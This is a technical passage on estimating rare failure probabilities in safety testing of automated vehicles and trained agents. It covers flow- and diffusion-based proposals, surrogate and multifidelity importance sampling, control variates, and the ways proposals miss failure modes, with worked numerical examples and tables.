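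The problem is worse if the measure identifies a critical moment but the wrong manoeuvre, because the proposal then makes the dangerous manoeuvre rarer than in ordinary traffic. With ε = 0.5 in the 2021 method, a manoeuvre with an estimated challenge of zero becomes half as common. In the 2023 method, it can become about a thousand times less common, because the network can assign 99.9% of the probability to another manoeuvre.

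Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced such a failure in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They simulated a car overtaking two others and computed the criticality with a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car under test. The estimate did not converge to the crash rate from naive Monte Carlo. They explain that the proposal may have left out situations in which the surrogate stays safe but the car under test crashes.

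Averaging the proposals from a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate solved the problem for all three tested cars, but it reduced the number of tests by a factor of only 27 to 36. Learning each surrogate's weight from the car's own behaviour raised this factor to between 43 and 46.

Even then, the surrogates must together identify every state that is dangerous for the car under test, and a tester cannot verify this when the car is a black box. The 2026 test used a model of human driving as its surrogate, which does not predict that Autoware might get stuck in a roundabout because another vehicle has moved slightly into its path.

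## Training flows and diffusion models as proposals

A normal distribution, or a mixture of a few, fits a curved or scattered failure region badly. Generative models, which are neural networks that turn random noise into realistic samples, can learn much more complicated shapes. Testers use two kinds to produce failures, normalizing flows and diffusion models. A flow gives the density of each sample, which testers need to compute its importance weight, but a diffusion model does not give this density directly.

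### How a flow gives both a sample and its density

The comparison on German motorways used a normalizing flow to fit the input distribution, but here the flow is the proposal. It again turns standard normal noise z into a sample x = f(z; θ), where f is an invertible function with trainable parameters θ. The density of x is q(x; θ) = φ(z)/|det ∂f/∂z|. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) recommends flows as proposals because many of them are easy to sample from and have densities that are easy to compute.

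An arbitrary network would be hard to invert, so many flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts and changes only one of them:

x_a = z_a, x_b = z_b · exp(s(z_a)) + t(z_a).

The functions s and t can be neural networks of any architecture, because inverting the layer only requires subtracting t and dividing by exp(s). The log-determinant of the layer's Jacobian is the sum of the outputs of s. Later layers change the part that this layer leaves unchanged, and the log-determinants of all the layers are added together.

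Suppose a system has two standard normal inputs and the flow has a single layer with exp(s) = 0.5 and t(z_a) = 4 − z_a². The layer keeps z_a and maps z_b to 0.5z_b + 4 − z_a², so the samples form a curved band. The noise z = (1, 0.6) becomes x = (1, 3.3), and its weight is 0.5 · φ(3.3)/φ(0.6), or about 0.0026, where φ is the standard normal density.

### The loss and the easier levels

To train the flow, the tester minimises

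L(θ) = −Σ w̄ᵢ log q(xᵢ; θ),

where w̄ᵢ is the weight of failure i divided by the total weight of all failures. This is the cross-entropy objective with its sign reversed. Inserting the flow's density gives, apart from a constant,

L(θ) = Σ w̄ᵢ [½|zᵢ|² + log |det ∂f/∂z|], with zᵢ = f⁻¹(xᵢ).

The first term is small when the failures correspond to noise near the origin. The second term penalises a flow that achieves this by spreading its samples over a large volume.

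For the simplest flow, f(z) = μ + σz, the bracket is (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ. Setting the derivatives of its weighted sum to zero makes μ the weighted mean of the failures and σ² their weighted variance, which is the ordinary cross-entropy update. Neural networks have no such formula, so the tester reduces the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is with respect to θ, so the simulator can remain a black box.

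As in the cross-entropy method, training has to begin with easier events. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*, give an example with two standard normal inputs, where a failure is any point inside either of two circles of radius 1, centred on (3.8, 3.8) and (−3.8, −3.8). Training directly on this event did not work. They instead started with circles of radius 5.2 and shrank them to 4, 3, 2 and finally 1, freezing the layers already trained and adding new ones at each level.

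Their loss is the reverse divergence, ∫ q log(q/target) dx, which averages over the flow's own samples. Its gradient passes through the failure score, so training needs a differentiable simulator. The loss also penalises a missing failure mode only lightly. If q matches one of two equally likely modes exactly and ignores the other, the reverse divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas the forward divergence underlying the cross-entropy loss is infinite. The reverse version still performed significantly better in their experiments.

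With about 32,000 simulator calls, their estimates for the two circles, where P_F is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, were typically off by a factor of 1.3. On a problem involving a ResNet, a common type of image network, with 62 random inputs and P_F = 6 × 10⁻⁵, their estimates were typically off by a factor of four after 18,000 calls. Subset simulation, a method related to splitting that moves samples through the levels with Markov chains, was slightly more accurate on this problem with 20,000 calls.

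### An estimate with 100 inputs

Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, avoid differentiating the simulator. Their proposal passes a mixture of normal distributions through one shared flow. In the version they tested in high dimensions, the procedure is:

1. Draw 100 conditions, most of them from the current proposal and the rest from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and run the simulator.
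2. Weight each run using a smooth failure indicator, which becomes stricter as training proceeds.
3. Adjust the flow to reduce a blend of the cross-entropy loss and the reverse divergence, with an extra term that pushes the mixture components apart.
4. After 700 rounds, draw 2,000 fresh conditions from the learned proposal and average the weighted failures.

One test problem has 100 standard normal inputs and the score

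S(x) = (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/10 − 2.5(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)² − (x₄ − x₅ − x₆)⁴ − (x₇ − x₈ − x₉)⁸,

with failure at 4. The first term alone would give a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The other terms make failure about 90 times rarer, because nine of the inputs must also nearly cancel in groups of three.

Over 100 repetitions, the estimates averaged 3.43 × 10⁻⁷, the same as the reference value from ten billion naive runs. Their relative standard deviation was 6%. Each estimate took 72,000 simulator calls, whereas naive Monte Carlo would need about 800 million for the same accuracy. The relative standard deviation rose to 10% with 200 inputs and 13% with 300.

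A spread of 6% from 2,000 final runs corresponds to a relative variance of about 7 per run, not much more than that of a well-placed normal proposal in one dimension. Training accounted for 70,000 of the 72,000 calls, so once the flow is good, extra precision takes relatively few additional calls.

*Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a flow once on the outcomes of ordinary simulations, such as the final state of a racing car, and then runs the cross-entropy method on the noise z. The input and proposal distributions both pass through the same f, so the determinants cancel and the weight is φ(z)/q(z). To decide which z count as failures, the method draws the smallest possible ellipsoid around known failures. It therefore estimates the probability of that ellipsoid under the trained flow, and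 extra samples cannot correct an error in the ellipsoid or the flow.

### Diffusion models as failure generators

A diffusion model turns noise into a sample through many small random steps. During training, the tester takes example data x₀ and gradually buries it in noise:

x_k = √(1 − β_k) · x_{k−1} + √β_k · ε_k, for k = 1, …, K,

where ε_k is standard normal and β_k sets the amount of noise. A network learns to undo each step by predicting the mean of x_{k−1} from x_k. To generate a new sample, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network K times, adding a little fresh noise as it goes.

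In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to produce disturbances, such as sensor errors, for a requested failure score. They begin with runs sampled from the input distribution. In each round, they request scores between the current level and failure, simulate the system with the resulting disturbances, raise the level, and retrain the model on all stored runs that reach the new level. They apply the method to problems with up to 1,200 random inputs.

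This training does not weight the runs by p/q. Conditioning the model on a particular score partly replaces the weights, because a perfect model would produce the runs with that score in their natural proportions. But the errors a real model makes enter the next round's training data uncorrected.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with the cross-entropy method at a simulated four-way intersection. The car under test approaches from the south, and another vehicle approaches from one of the four directions. The car observes the other vehicle's relative position and velocity 23 times with random error, which gives 92 random inputs. The researchers trained a separate diffusion model for each direction, with the vehicles' starting state as an input. The cross-entropy baseline fitted a single normal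 distribution.

They judged the samples by three measures. The failure rate is the share of generated runs that end in a collision. Density measures how well the generated failures match the regions where true failures are common, and is about 1 for a perfect match. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated failure nearby. In the table, each pair lists the diffusion model's value first and the cross-entropy method's second.

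| Other vehicle comes from | P_F from naive Monte Carlo | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| West | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94% / 0.69% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.60% / 1.38% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |
| North | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48% / 1.30% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |

The diffusion model had better density and coverage wherever a comparison was possible. Its advantage in failure rate was large only for the southern approach, where the cross-entropy method found no failures. For the northern approach, the cross-entropy method produced collisions nearly three times as often, but they were less varied. The cross-entropy method used a single normal distribution, which is a weak baseline for 92 inputs, so the results do not show how diffusion would compare with the mixtures and directional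 families designed for such problems.

Testers also can't measure coverage when they most need it, because it requires a set of true failures. Wang and colleagues ran 771 million naive simulations over three weeks to obtain theirs, which is already enough to estimate P_F to within about 3%.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion sampler on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Another vehicle cuts in, and the sampler adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. After 1,000 training runs, 9 of 300 generated runs ended in a collision, compared with none of 2,000 naive runs. In four of the nine, it was too late to prevent the collision by braking. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

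### Generating failures and estimating their probability

The truck's failure probability is not 3%, the share of generated runs that collided. To recover it, each collision would need a weight, and Warner and colleagues do not compute any, despite the "importance sampling" in their title. The obstacle is the density of a diffusion model's output,

q(x₀) = ∫ q(x_K) · ∏ q(x_{k−1} | x_k) dx₁ … dx_K,

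which adds up every sequence of noisy versions that could have led to x₀. There is no practical formula for it.

One way round this is to weight the whole sequence. Let r(x_k | x_{k−1}) be the known density of the noise-adding step, and set

w = p(x₀) · ∏ r(x_k | x_{k−1}) / [q(x_K) · ∏ q(x_{k−1} | x_k)].

Every factor is computable. The mean of I(x₀) · w under the model is ∫ I(x₀) p(x₀) ∏ r(x_k | x_{k−1}) dx₀ … dx_K, which equals P_F because each r integrates to one. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but its variance is at least as large as it would be with the exact q(x₀), and small mismatches multiply over the K steps.

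Another option is to replace the random steps with a deterministic differential equation that leads from noise to data. The diffusion model then becomes a continuous flow, and the tester can compute a sample's density by adding up how much the equation stretches space along the sample's path. This takes many network evaluations per sample, and solving the equation in finite steps introduces some error.

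The problem is easier when the input distribution is a diffusion model. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model trained on climate data and shifts the mean of each step towards the rare event. The original and shifted steps are normal distributions with the same covariance, so the ratio of their densities is simple to compute. A sample's weight is the product of these ratios over all steps, as in a simulated drive. When a few samples carry most of the weight, the method copies those and drops others. For hot, dry extremes with probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, this was 9 to 1,413 times faster than naive Monte Carlo. The estimate is unbiased for the probability under the diffusion model, which may differ from the probability in the real climate.

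The flow-trained proposals of Gao and colleagues and of Helal and Elvira both yield estimates of P_F for a stated input distribution. The diffusion samplers for the F-16, the intersection and the truck generate failures but do not estimate P_F. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses diffusion for falsification, so it also belongs with the search methods.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crash scenarios but doesn't estimate their probability. CrashSim takes a recorded traffic scene, uses a vision-language model to pick a plausible conflict, retrieves a similar real crash, and steers a diffusion model towards it. Its simulated drivers brake in response to danger, whereas those from two competing generators mostly keep accelerating. The researchers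 generated more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes and used them to compare five driving planners.

CrashSim also approximates the real mix of crash types, but this does not supply the missing weights. Suppose 30% of generated crashes and 30% of real ones are rear-end collisions. Those percentages could match whether crashes happened once in a thousand miles or once in a million. Converting a planner's crash rate on the generated set into a rate per mile therefore requires knowing how often ordinary traffic produces such scenes.

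### What can go wrong in training

A flow has far more parameters than a normal distribution. The flow for 100 inputs has a few hundred thousand, and in the example from Kroese and colleagues, 10,000 runs per stage were too few to fit even 80. If the tester trains repeatedly on the same few failures, the flow can lower its loss without limit by concentrating more and more tightly around them. New failures elsewhere then get enormous weights. To prevent this, the tester can compute the loss on failures kept out of training and stop when it starts to rise. Drawing new runs in every round, as Helal and Elvira do, also helps.

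Light tails are harder to notice. When a flow's stretching is bounded, normal noise produces samples whose tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's. In the example with two inputs, the variance of x_b for a given x_a is 0.25, which is below one half, so the estimate has infinite variance if the failure region extends indefinitely in that direction. The Cauchy samples do not prevent this, because the final 2,000 runs come from the flow alone.

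Drawing a share ε of the final runs from p and computing the weights with the mixture density limits each weight to 1/ε, as in the traffic proposals, so the variance is finite. The relative variance is then at most 1/(ε · P_F). For ε = 0.1, this bound is ten times the relative variance of naive sampling, so the mixture does not make a poor flow efficient.

The network also learns only from failures that the search has reached. On a funnel-shaped distribution with 51 inputs, an earlier flow method called REIN gave an average estimate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, when the true value was 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. Separate failure regions are particularly difficult because a flow is continuous and cannot split one cloud of noise into disconnected pieces. Helal and Elvira tested this by defining failure as |x₁x₂| ≥ 10, which gives four equally likely regions. With two mixture components and 100 runs per round, the typical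 error was 49%, about the same as missing two of the four regions. Using ten times as many runs per round reduced the error only to 38%. With four components and the original 100 runs, it was 2%, but choosing four required knowing how many regions there were.

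## Reducing simulation cost with surrogates and cheaper simulators

The flow with 100 inputs took 72,000 simulator runs for one estimate. If each run took ten minutes, that would be 500 days on one machine. A surrogate, which is a faster model of the same system, can replace many of these runs. It may be a coarser or simplified simulator, or a statistical model fitted to earlier runs. The tester can compute the estimate with the surrogate instead of the simulator, or use the surrogate only to choose the proposal.

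### Replacing the simulator or guiding it

If the surrogate replaces the simulator, the expected value of the estimate is

P_F + P(false alarm) − P(missed failure),

where a false alarm is a passing run that the surrogate classes as a failure, and both probabilities are under p. Extra surrogate runs do not reduce this bias. Most of it usually comes from conditions near the failure boundary, where a small error in the score changes the outcome.

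If the surrogate only guides the choice of q, the full simulator evaluates every final run, and the estimate stays unbiased under the usual support condition. Errors in the surrogate then affect only the variance of the estimate.

The normal tail shows both effects. The system fails when Z ≥ 4, so P_F = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, but the surrogate's failure boundary is at a different value. In the last column, the proposal is a normal distribution of width 1 centred on the surrogate's boundary.

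| Surrogate's boundary | Estimate from the surrogate alone | Full runs for 10% relative standard error, surrogate as guide |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ (7 times too high) | 565 |
| 4 (correct) | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 451 |
| 4.2 | 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ (58% too low) | 449 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ (110 times too low) | 710 |

When the surrogate only guides the sampling, a misplaced boundary therefore does little harm, but missing a whole failure mode does far more. If the system also fails below −4 and the surrogate does not reproduce this, a proposal centred on 4 has a relative variance of about 10¹⁵, and almost every test will give half the true value.

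### Multifidelity importance sampling

Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Multifidelity importance sampling*, turned the second use into a general method:

1. Draw many conditions from p and run the surrogate on each.
2. Keep the conditions that the surrogate classes as failures.
3. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to them.
4. Draw a small number of fresh conditions from the mixture, run the full simulator on each, and average the weighted failures.

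The surrogate and the full simulator can both be black boxes, and the estimate is provably unbiased without any guarantee that the surrogate is accurate. On nonlinear and time-dependent problems, the method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than importance sampling with the full simulator alone.

The first step is naive Monte Carlo on the surrogate, so very rare failures are still a problem. In their 2017 talk *Multifidelity importance sampling methods for rare event simulation*, Peherstorfer, Willcox and colleagues say it works well for probabilities above about 10⁻⁵. At a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁹, collecting 100 surrogate failures takes 17 billion surrogate runs, or more than six months at a millisecond each.

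In *Multifidelity Preconditioning of the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare Event Simulation*, Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox (2018) first run the cross-entropy method on the model that takes the least compute. When that run reaches the failure threshold, its fitted proposal becomes the starting point for the next more accurate model, and so on up to the full simulator. In the tail example with the surrogate boundary at 4.2, the surrogate stages end with a proposal mean of 4.42. About two thirds of the first full-simulator runs then fail, so the full simulator needs one fitting stage instead of three.

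One example in the talk is a heat-flow problem with two random inputs, five grids of increasing fineness and a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Most stages ran on the coarse grids, and total runtime was almost a hundred times shorter than with the finest grid alone. In a simulation of a reacting flow, with a probability of about 10⁻⁶, the number of stages run on the full model fell from about five to one.

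Fitting a mixture of normals becomes difficult with many inputs. *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Cheng and Doostan, 2025) instead generates samples by following the surrogate's gradient while adding noise, so the surrogate must be differentiable. The paper reports lower errors, especially with many inputs and few runs of the full simulator.

### Choosing simulator runs with a Gaussian process

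When no faster simulator exists, the tester can fit a surrogate to runs of the full simulator. A Gaussian process is a common choice because its predictions include a measure of uncertainty. It models the score as a random function whose values at nearby conditions are similar. After fitting, it gives the score at each untested condition x a normal distribution with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x).

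To estimate P_F, the surrogate needs only to put each condition on the correct side of γ. Active learning therefore spends simulator runs where the sign of S(x) − γ is most uncertain. One popular rule, U-learning, computes

U(x) = |m(x) − γ| / s(x)

for a large set of candidates and runs the simulator where U is smallest. Under the model, the chance that the surrogate puts x on the wrong side is Φ(−U). With γ = 4, a condition with mean 3.9 and standard deviation 0.05 has U = 2 and a 2.3% chance of being misclassified. One with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.5 has U = 1 and a 16% chance, so the simulator runs that one first, although its predicted score is further from the threshold. The tester refits after each run, and often stops when every candidate has U of at least 2.

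*Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) reviews methods that also choose which simulator to run, by weighing the information each run is expected to provide against the computation it requires. A coarse simulator can classify most of the input space as safe or failing, so the full simulator is needed only in a narrow band around the boundary between the two.

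The surrogate's stated uncertainty depends on the assumption that the score varies smoothly. Where the score jumps, as in the pedestrian example, the surrogate can be wrong on the far side of the jump even though its stated uncertainty is low. It is therefore safer to use the surrogate as a guide to where to run the full simulator. *CAMERA* (2022) fits a mixture of normals to the failures that its Gaussian process predicts, then runs the full simulator on samples from the mixture. It finds those predicted failures by searching ten million uniform samples, which is feasible only with few inputs. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) also combines a Gaussian process with multifidelity importance sampling.

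### Correcting the surrogate's estimate

A third option is to keep the surrogate in the estimate and measure its bias. Let Î(x) be 1 when the surrogate predicts failure and 0 otherwise. Then

P_F = ∫ Î(x) p(x) dx + ∫ [I(x) − Î(x)] p(x) dx.

The first integral can be estimated almost exactly because it needs only the surrogate. The second integral is the correction, which *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates by importance sampling with full runs. Only runs where the two models disagree contribute to the correction.

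In the tail example, a surrogate boundary at 4.02 makes the surrogate's own estimate 8% too low. With the correction, reaching a 10% relative standard error takes about 80 full runs instead of 450. With the boundary at 4.2, it takes about 410 runs, so the correction saves many runs only when the surrogate is accurate. The tester should also keep the correction runs separate from the training runs, because a Gaussian process fitted without noise passes exactly through its training points. A correction computed at those points is zero, however large the bias is elsewhere.

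The correction alone does not make rare failures affordable. Chaudhuri and Willcox give a formula for the gain from combining two models without changing the input distribution. If a surrogate run costs a fraction c of a full one, and ρ is the correlation between the two failure indicators, the best split of a given budget multiplies the mean squared error by

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√c)².

With the surrogate boundary at 4.2, ρ is 0.65. Even if a surrogate run takes a thousandth of the compute of a full run, the factor is 0.61, so reaching a 10% error still takes as much compute as 1.9 million full runs.

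### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

All these methods need a surrogate that resembles the system under test. For a trained agent, earlier versions of the agent can provide one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on records from the agent's training to predict the probability f(x) of failure from the starting conditions x and the stage of training. Agents fail often early in training, so these records contain many failures even when the final agent almost never fails.

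The tester in their study controls only x, and the rest of each run is random. The mean square of one weighted run is then ∫ f(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx, and the best proposal is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Starting conditions that are a hundred times more likely to lead to failure become ten times more common relative to p. To sample from this proposal, the tester draws x from p and accepts it with probability √f(x). Multiplying f by a constant does not change the proposal, so the network needs to predict only the relative risk of different starting conditions, not how much safer the final agent is.

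They tested agents in two simulated environments. In TORCS, a driving simulator, an agent steers a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, an agent keeps a humanoid body with 21 joints standing and fails if it falls. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find a failure (the median over five agents) and to estimate the failure probability reliably. An estimate counts as reliable if it is within a factor of three of the true value with 95% probability.

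| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Driving: reliable estimate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: reliable estimate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Estimation gains much less than search because it has to sample every important kind of failure, not just find one. Training the humanoid took about 300,000 episodes, and estimating its failure rate reliably by random testing would have taken more.

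The method depends on early and late agents failing in related ways. If training removed all the early failure modes and left a new one, the predictor would assign it a low probability, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the estimate would then often be too low. Taking the square root of the prediction reduces the effect of such errors, since a prediction 10,000 times too low makes those starts only 100 times too rare. They checked their results against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, but a much safer agent would need too many episodes for this check to be practical. They also suggest running random tests alongside the method and using those results if they include several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only when failures are common enough for random tests to find.

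### Adapting one driving test to different vehicles

In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) adjust the results after testing to account for a car that behaves differently from the surrogates, rather than adapting the traffic to it.

A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that is correlated with the result. Subtracting a multiple of its deviation from that mean reduces noise without changing the expected value. If the proposal q is a mixture of densities q₁, …, q_J, one for each surrogate, then the ratio q_j(x)/q(x) has mean 1 under q, so q_j(x)/q(x) − 1 is a control variate with mean zero. A linear regression of the weighted results on these variables finds the best multiples, and its intercept is the adjusted estimate.

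In the six-condition braking example, suppose that q₁ always samples snow at night, q₂ always samples a wet road by day, and the mixture draws from each half the time. A run contributes 0.002 in snow and zero otherwise. The control variate q₁/q − 1 is 1 in snow and −1 otherwise. Subtracting 0.001 times this variable makes every result exactly 0.001, the true failure probability. Only one component has to be perfect, and we can identify it by regression.

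A long drive has too many control variates because each time step could follow any of the surrogates. With 10 surrogates and 10 seconds of driving at 10 steps per second, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Yang and colleagues therefore use only the critical moments. They group the drives by the number of these moments and fit a separate regression for each group.

They tested this on the overtaking problem described earlier, with three surrogates. To reach a 30% half-width, naive Monte Carlo took 121 million tests, importance sampling 6.76 million, and importance sampling with control variates 592,000. The last figure was lucky, because when they shuffled the results 200 times, the averages were 8.71 million tests without control variates and 1.29 million with them, or about 7 times fewer. Across cars with different driving parameters, control variates cut the number of tests by a further factor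 of 10 on average. The reduction was smallest for the car identical to one of the surrogates, because ordinary importance sampling already worked best there. An earlier version of the method, in Yang, He and colleagues (2022), *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, cut the number by a further factor of about 30 on a simpler overtaking test.

Estimating the multiples from the same drives introduces a small bias, which Yang and colleagues consider negligible. Their assumption is reasonable when each group has many more drives than coefficients. But three surrogates and nine critical moments allow 19,683 combinations, and a regression with too many coefficients can fit the noise and make the result look more precise than it is. The adjustment also cannot account for a kind of crash that never occurred in the test.

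### Dividing the budget

Let B be the cost of building the surrogate and the proposal, measured in full simulator runs, and let V be the resulting relative variance. For a relative standard error ε, the total cost is

B + V/ε².

Improving the surrogate is worthwhile only while the next improvement takes fewer runs than it saves in the final estimate. In the tail example, moving the surrogate's boundary from 5 to 4.2 saves about 260 final runs at ε = 10%, but only 65 at ε = 20%. If the move takes 100 runs, it is worthwhile at ε = 10% but not at ε = 20%. Moving the boundary from 4.2 to the correct value saves no final runs in either case.

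Alsup and Peherstorfer (2020), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, analyse the same trade-off. They find that the best surrogate for importance sampling is less accurate than engineers would normally require of a simulator replacement, and that choosing it this way gives speedups of up to ten times. In their bound, some variance remains even with a perfect surrogate, because the Gaussian proposal fitted to it has the wrong shape. Their theorem covers estimates that divide by the sum of the weights, so it is only a guide for estimating failure probabilities.

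When the final sample is very large, tuning usually takes a small share of the tests. In the 2024 overtaking study, Yang and colleagues used 35,000 to 49,000 tests, about 1% to 3% of the total, to adapt the mix of surrogates to each car, and saved between 420,000 and 2.1 million final tests. A surrogate that serves several versions of the same software can justify more effort, since that effort is spread across the versions.

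V is unknown at the start, but a pilot sample of a few hundred full runs from the current proposal gives a rough estimate. If the pilot misses a failure region, the estimate will be too low, and the tester will stop improving the surrogate too early.

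## Failure modes that the proposal misses

A final sample can miss a failure region just as a pilot sample can. The estimate then looks precise but leaves out much of the failure probability. This can happen even in a system with a single random input.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Let Z be a standard normal input, and let the system fail when Z ≥ 4 or Z ≤ −3.8. The right tail has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the left tail 7.23 × 10⁻⁵, so P_F = 1.04 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the tester knows only about the right tail and draws 10,000 inputs from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. An input x has weight exp(8 − 4x), as in the earlier one-tail example.

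About half the runs fail. In those runs, the estimate is close to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than a third of the true value. The reported relative standard error is about 2%, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3.0 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

To reach the left tail, a run must land 7.8 standard deviations below the centre of the proposal, which has probability 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. Its weight would be at least exp(23.2), or 1.2 × 10¹⁰. Only about one test in 32 billion would contain such a run, and that test would give an impossible failure probability of more than one million. These estimates average about 2.3 million, so they add 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the mean over all tests, which equals the left tail's missing probability. The estimate is therefore unbiased, although practically every test gives a result about 70% too low.

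The true relative variance is about 5 × 10¹⁴, so a 10% relative standard error would take 5 × 10¹⁶ runs, compared with 960,000 for naive Monte Carlo. The tester cannot detect this from the reported error or the usual numerical diagnostics, because both are computed from the same 10,000 runs, none of which reached the left tail. If the tester had drawn those runs from the input distribution instead, they would have had about an even chance of seeing a left-tail failure.

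### When a missed mode matters

Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a system that fails when Z ≥ γ or Z ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3 and the proposal centred on γ. The example above has γ = 4 and k = 0.95. As γ rises, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows faster than γ but only polynomially in it, the estimate almost always settles near the probability of the right tail alone. The relative variance computed from the sample grows at most in proportion to γ, so the tester sees no sign of a problem. Moving both thresholds in the example 50% further from zero, to 6 and −5.7, reduces the typical estimate from 30% of the true value to 14%.

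The theorem also covers harmless cases. If the left threshold is −5 instead of −3.8, the relative variance is still above 10¹⁵, but the left tail holds only 0.9% of P_F, so the typical estimate is only 0.9% too low. Bai and colleagues had such cases in mind when they questioned variance as a criterion. A black-box tester can't tell from the 10,000 runs whether the threshold is −5 or −3.8, because both produce the same runs.

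Finding the most probable failure does not solve the problem either. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, studied proposals based on large deviations theory, which identifies the most likely way for an event to happen as it becomes rarer. In some of their examples, the variance fell more slowly than that of naive Monte Carlo. In others, it rose as the event became rarer, or was infinite. In every example the event can happen in more than one way, and the corrected estimators give explicit weight to the less likely ways. In the two-tail system, the most probable failure is at −3.8. A proposal centred there typically gives an estimate of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30% too low, and the estimator's variance rises as the two thresholds move outward.

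### How fitting loses a mode

The cross-entropy method can lose a tail that it has already sampled. Suppose the failure score is the larger of Z and 0.2 − Z, and a score of at least 4 counts as failure, so failures occur when Z is at least 4 or at most −3.8. With unlimited samples and ρ = 0.1, a single normal proposal of width 1 stalls with its mean near −0.4, and the tester notices that the level has stopped rising. With small samples, the method can reach the threshold by dropping one of the tails.

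Suppose each stage has 1,000 runs and ρ = 0.01, so each fit uses ten runs. In the first stage, an average of 64% of the selected runs lie on the left, and in about half of all tests at least seven of the ten do. With seven on the left and three on the right, the new mean is about −1.1. A run now needs a score of about 3.6 to be selected, and the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 runs reaches that score on the right is about 0.15%. The next fit then uses only runs on the left, and the final proposal is centred near −4. Weights can correct an imbalance between the two sides only if both have runs.

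Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) observed this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, on a problem with two inputs and two dominating points. Estimates from a cross-entropy proposal with one normal component were consistently about 50% too low, yet their reported relative error was below 5% over most of the range. A mixture of two components performed well. Splitting uses no proposal, but its estimates were still 30% to 40% too low. Its later runs all descend from earlier ones, so a failure mode can be lost if none of the runs heading towards it survives an early stage.

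A mixture proposal can still miss failures if it has too few components. In their longer paper, Arief and colleagues define failure as leaving a five-dimensional ball, so every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point. Mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 components all underestimated the failure probability, though larger mixtures came closer.

Repeated tests can also agree on a wrong estimate. In the three-region problem of Gao and Karniadakis, the spread between repetitions of the smooth cross-entropy method fell from 61% to 7% as failures became rarer, because more of the estimates missed the third region.

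Flows and diffusion models can lose modes in the same way, because a mode without samples adds nothing to their training loss. In the intersection study, even the better of the two samplers missed many known failures.

### Testing the remedies on the two tails

The following table compares several proposals for the two-tail system.

| Proposal | Typical estimate from 10,000 runs | Runs for 10% relative standard error |
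|---|---|---|
| Normal centred on 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Equal mixture of normals centred on 4 and −3.8 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 510 |
| Normal centred on 0, standard deviation 3 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,100 |
| 90% normal centred on 4, 10% input distribution | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in 93% of tests | 6.7 million |
| Input distribution (naive Monte Carlo) | 0 to 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 960,000 |

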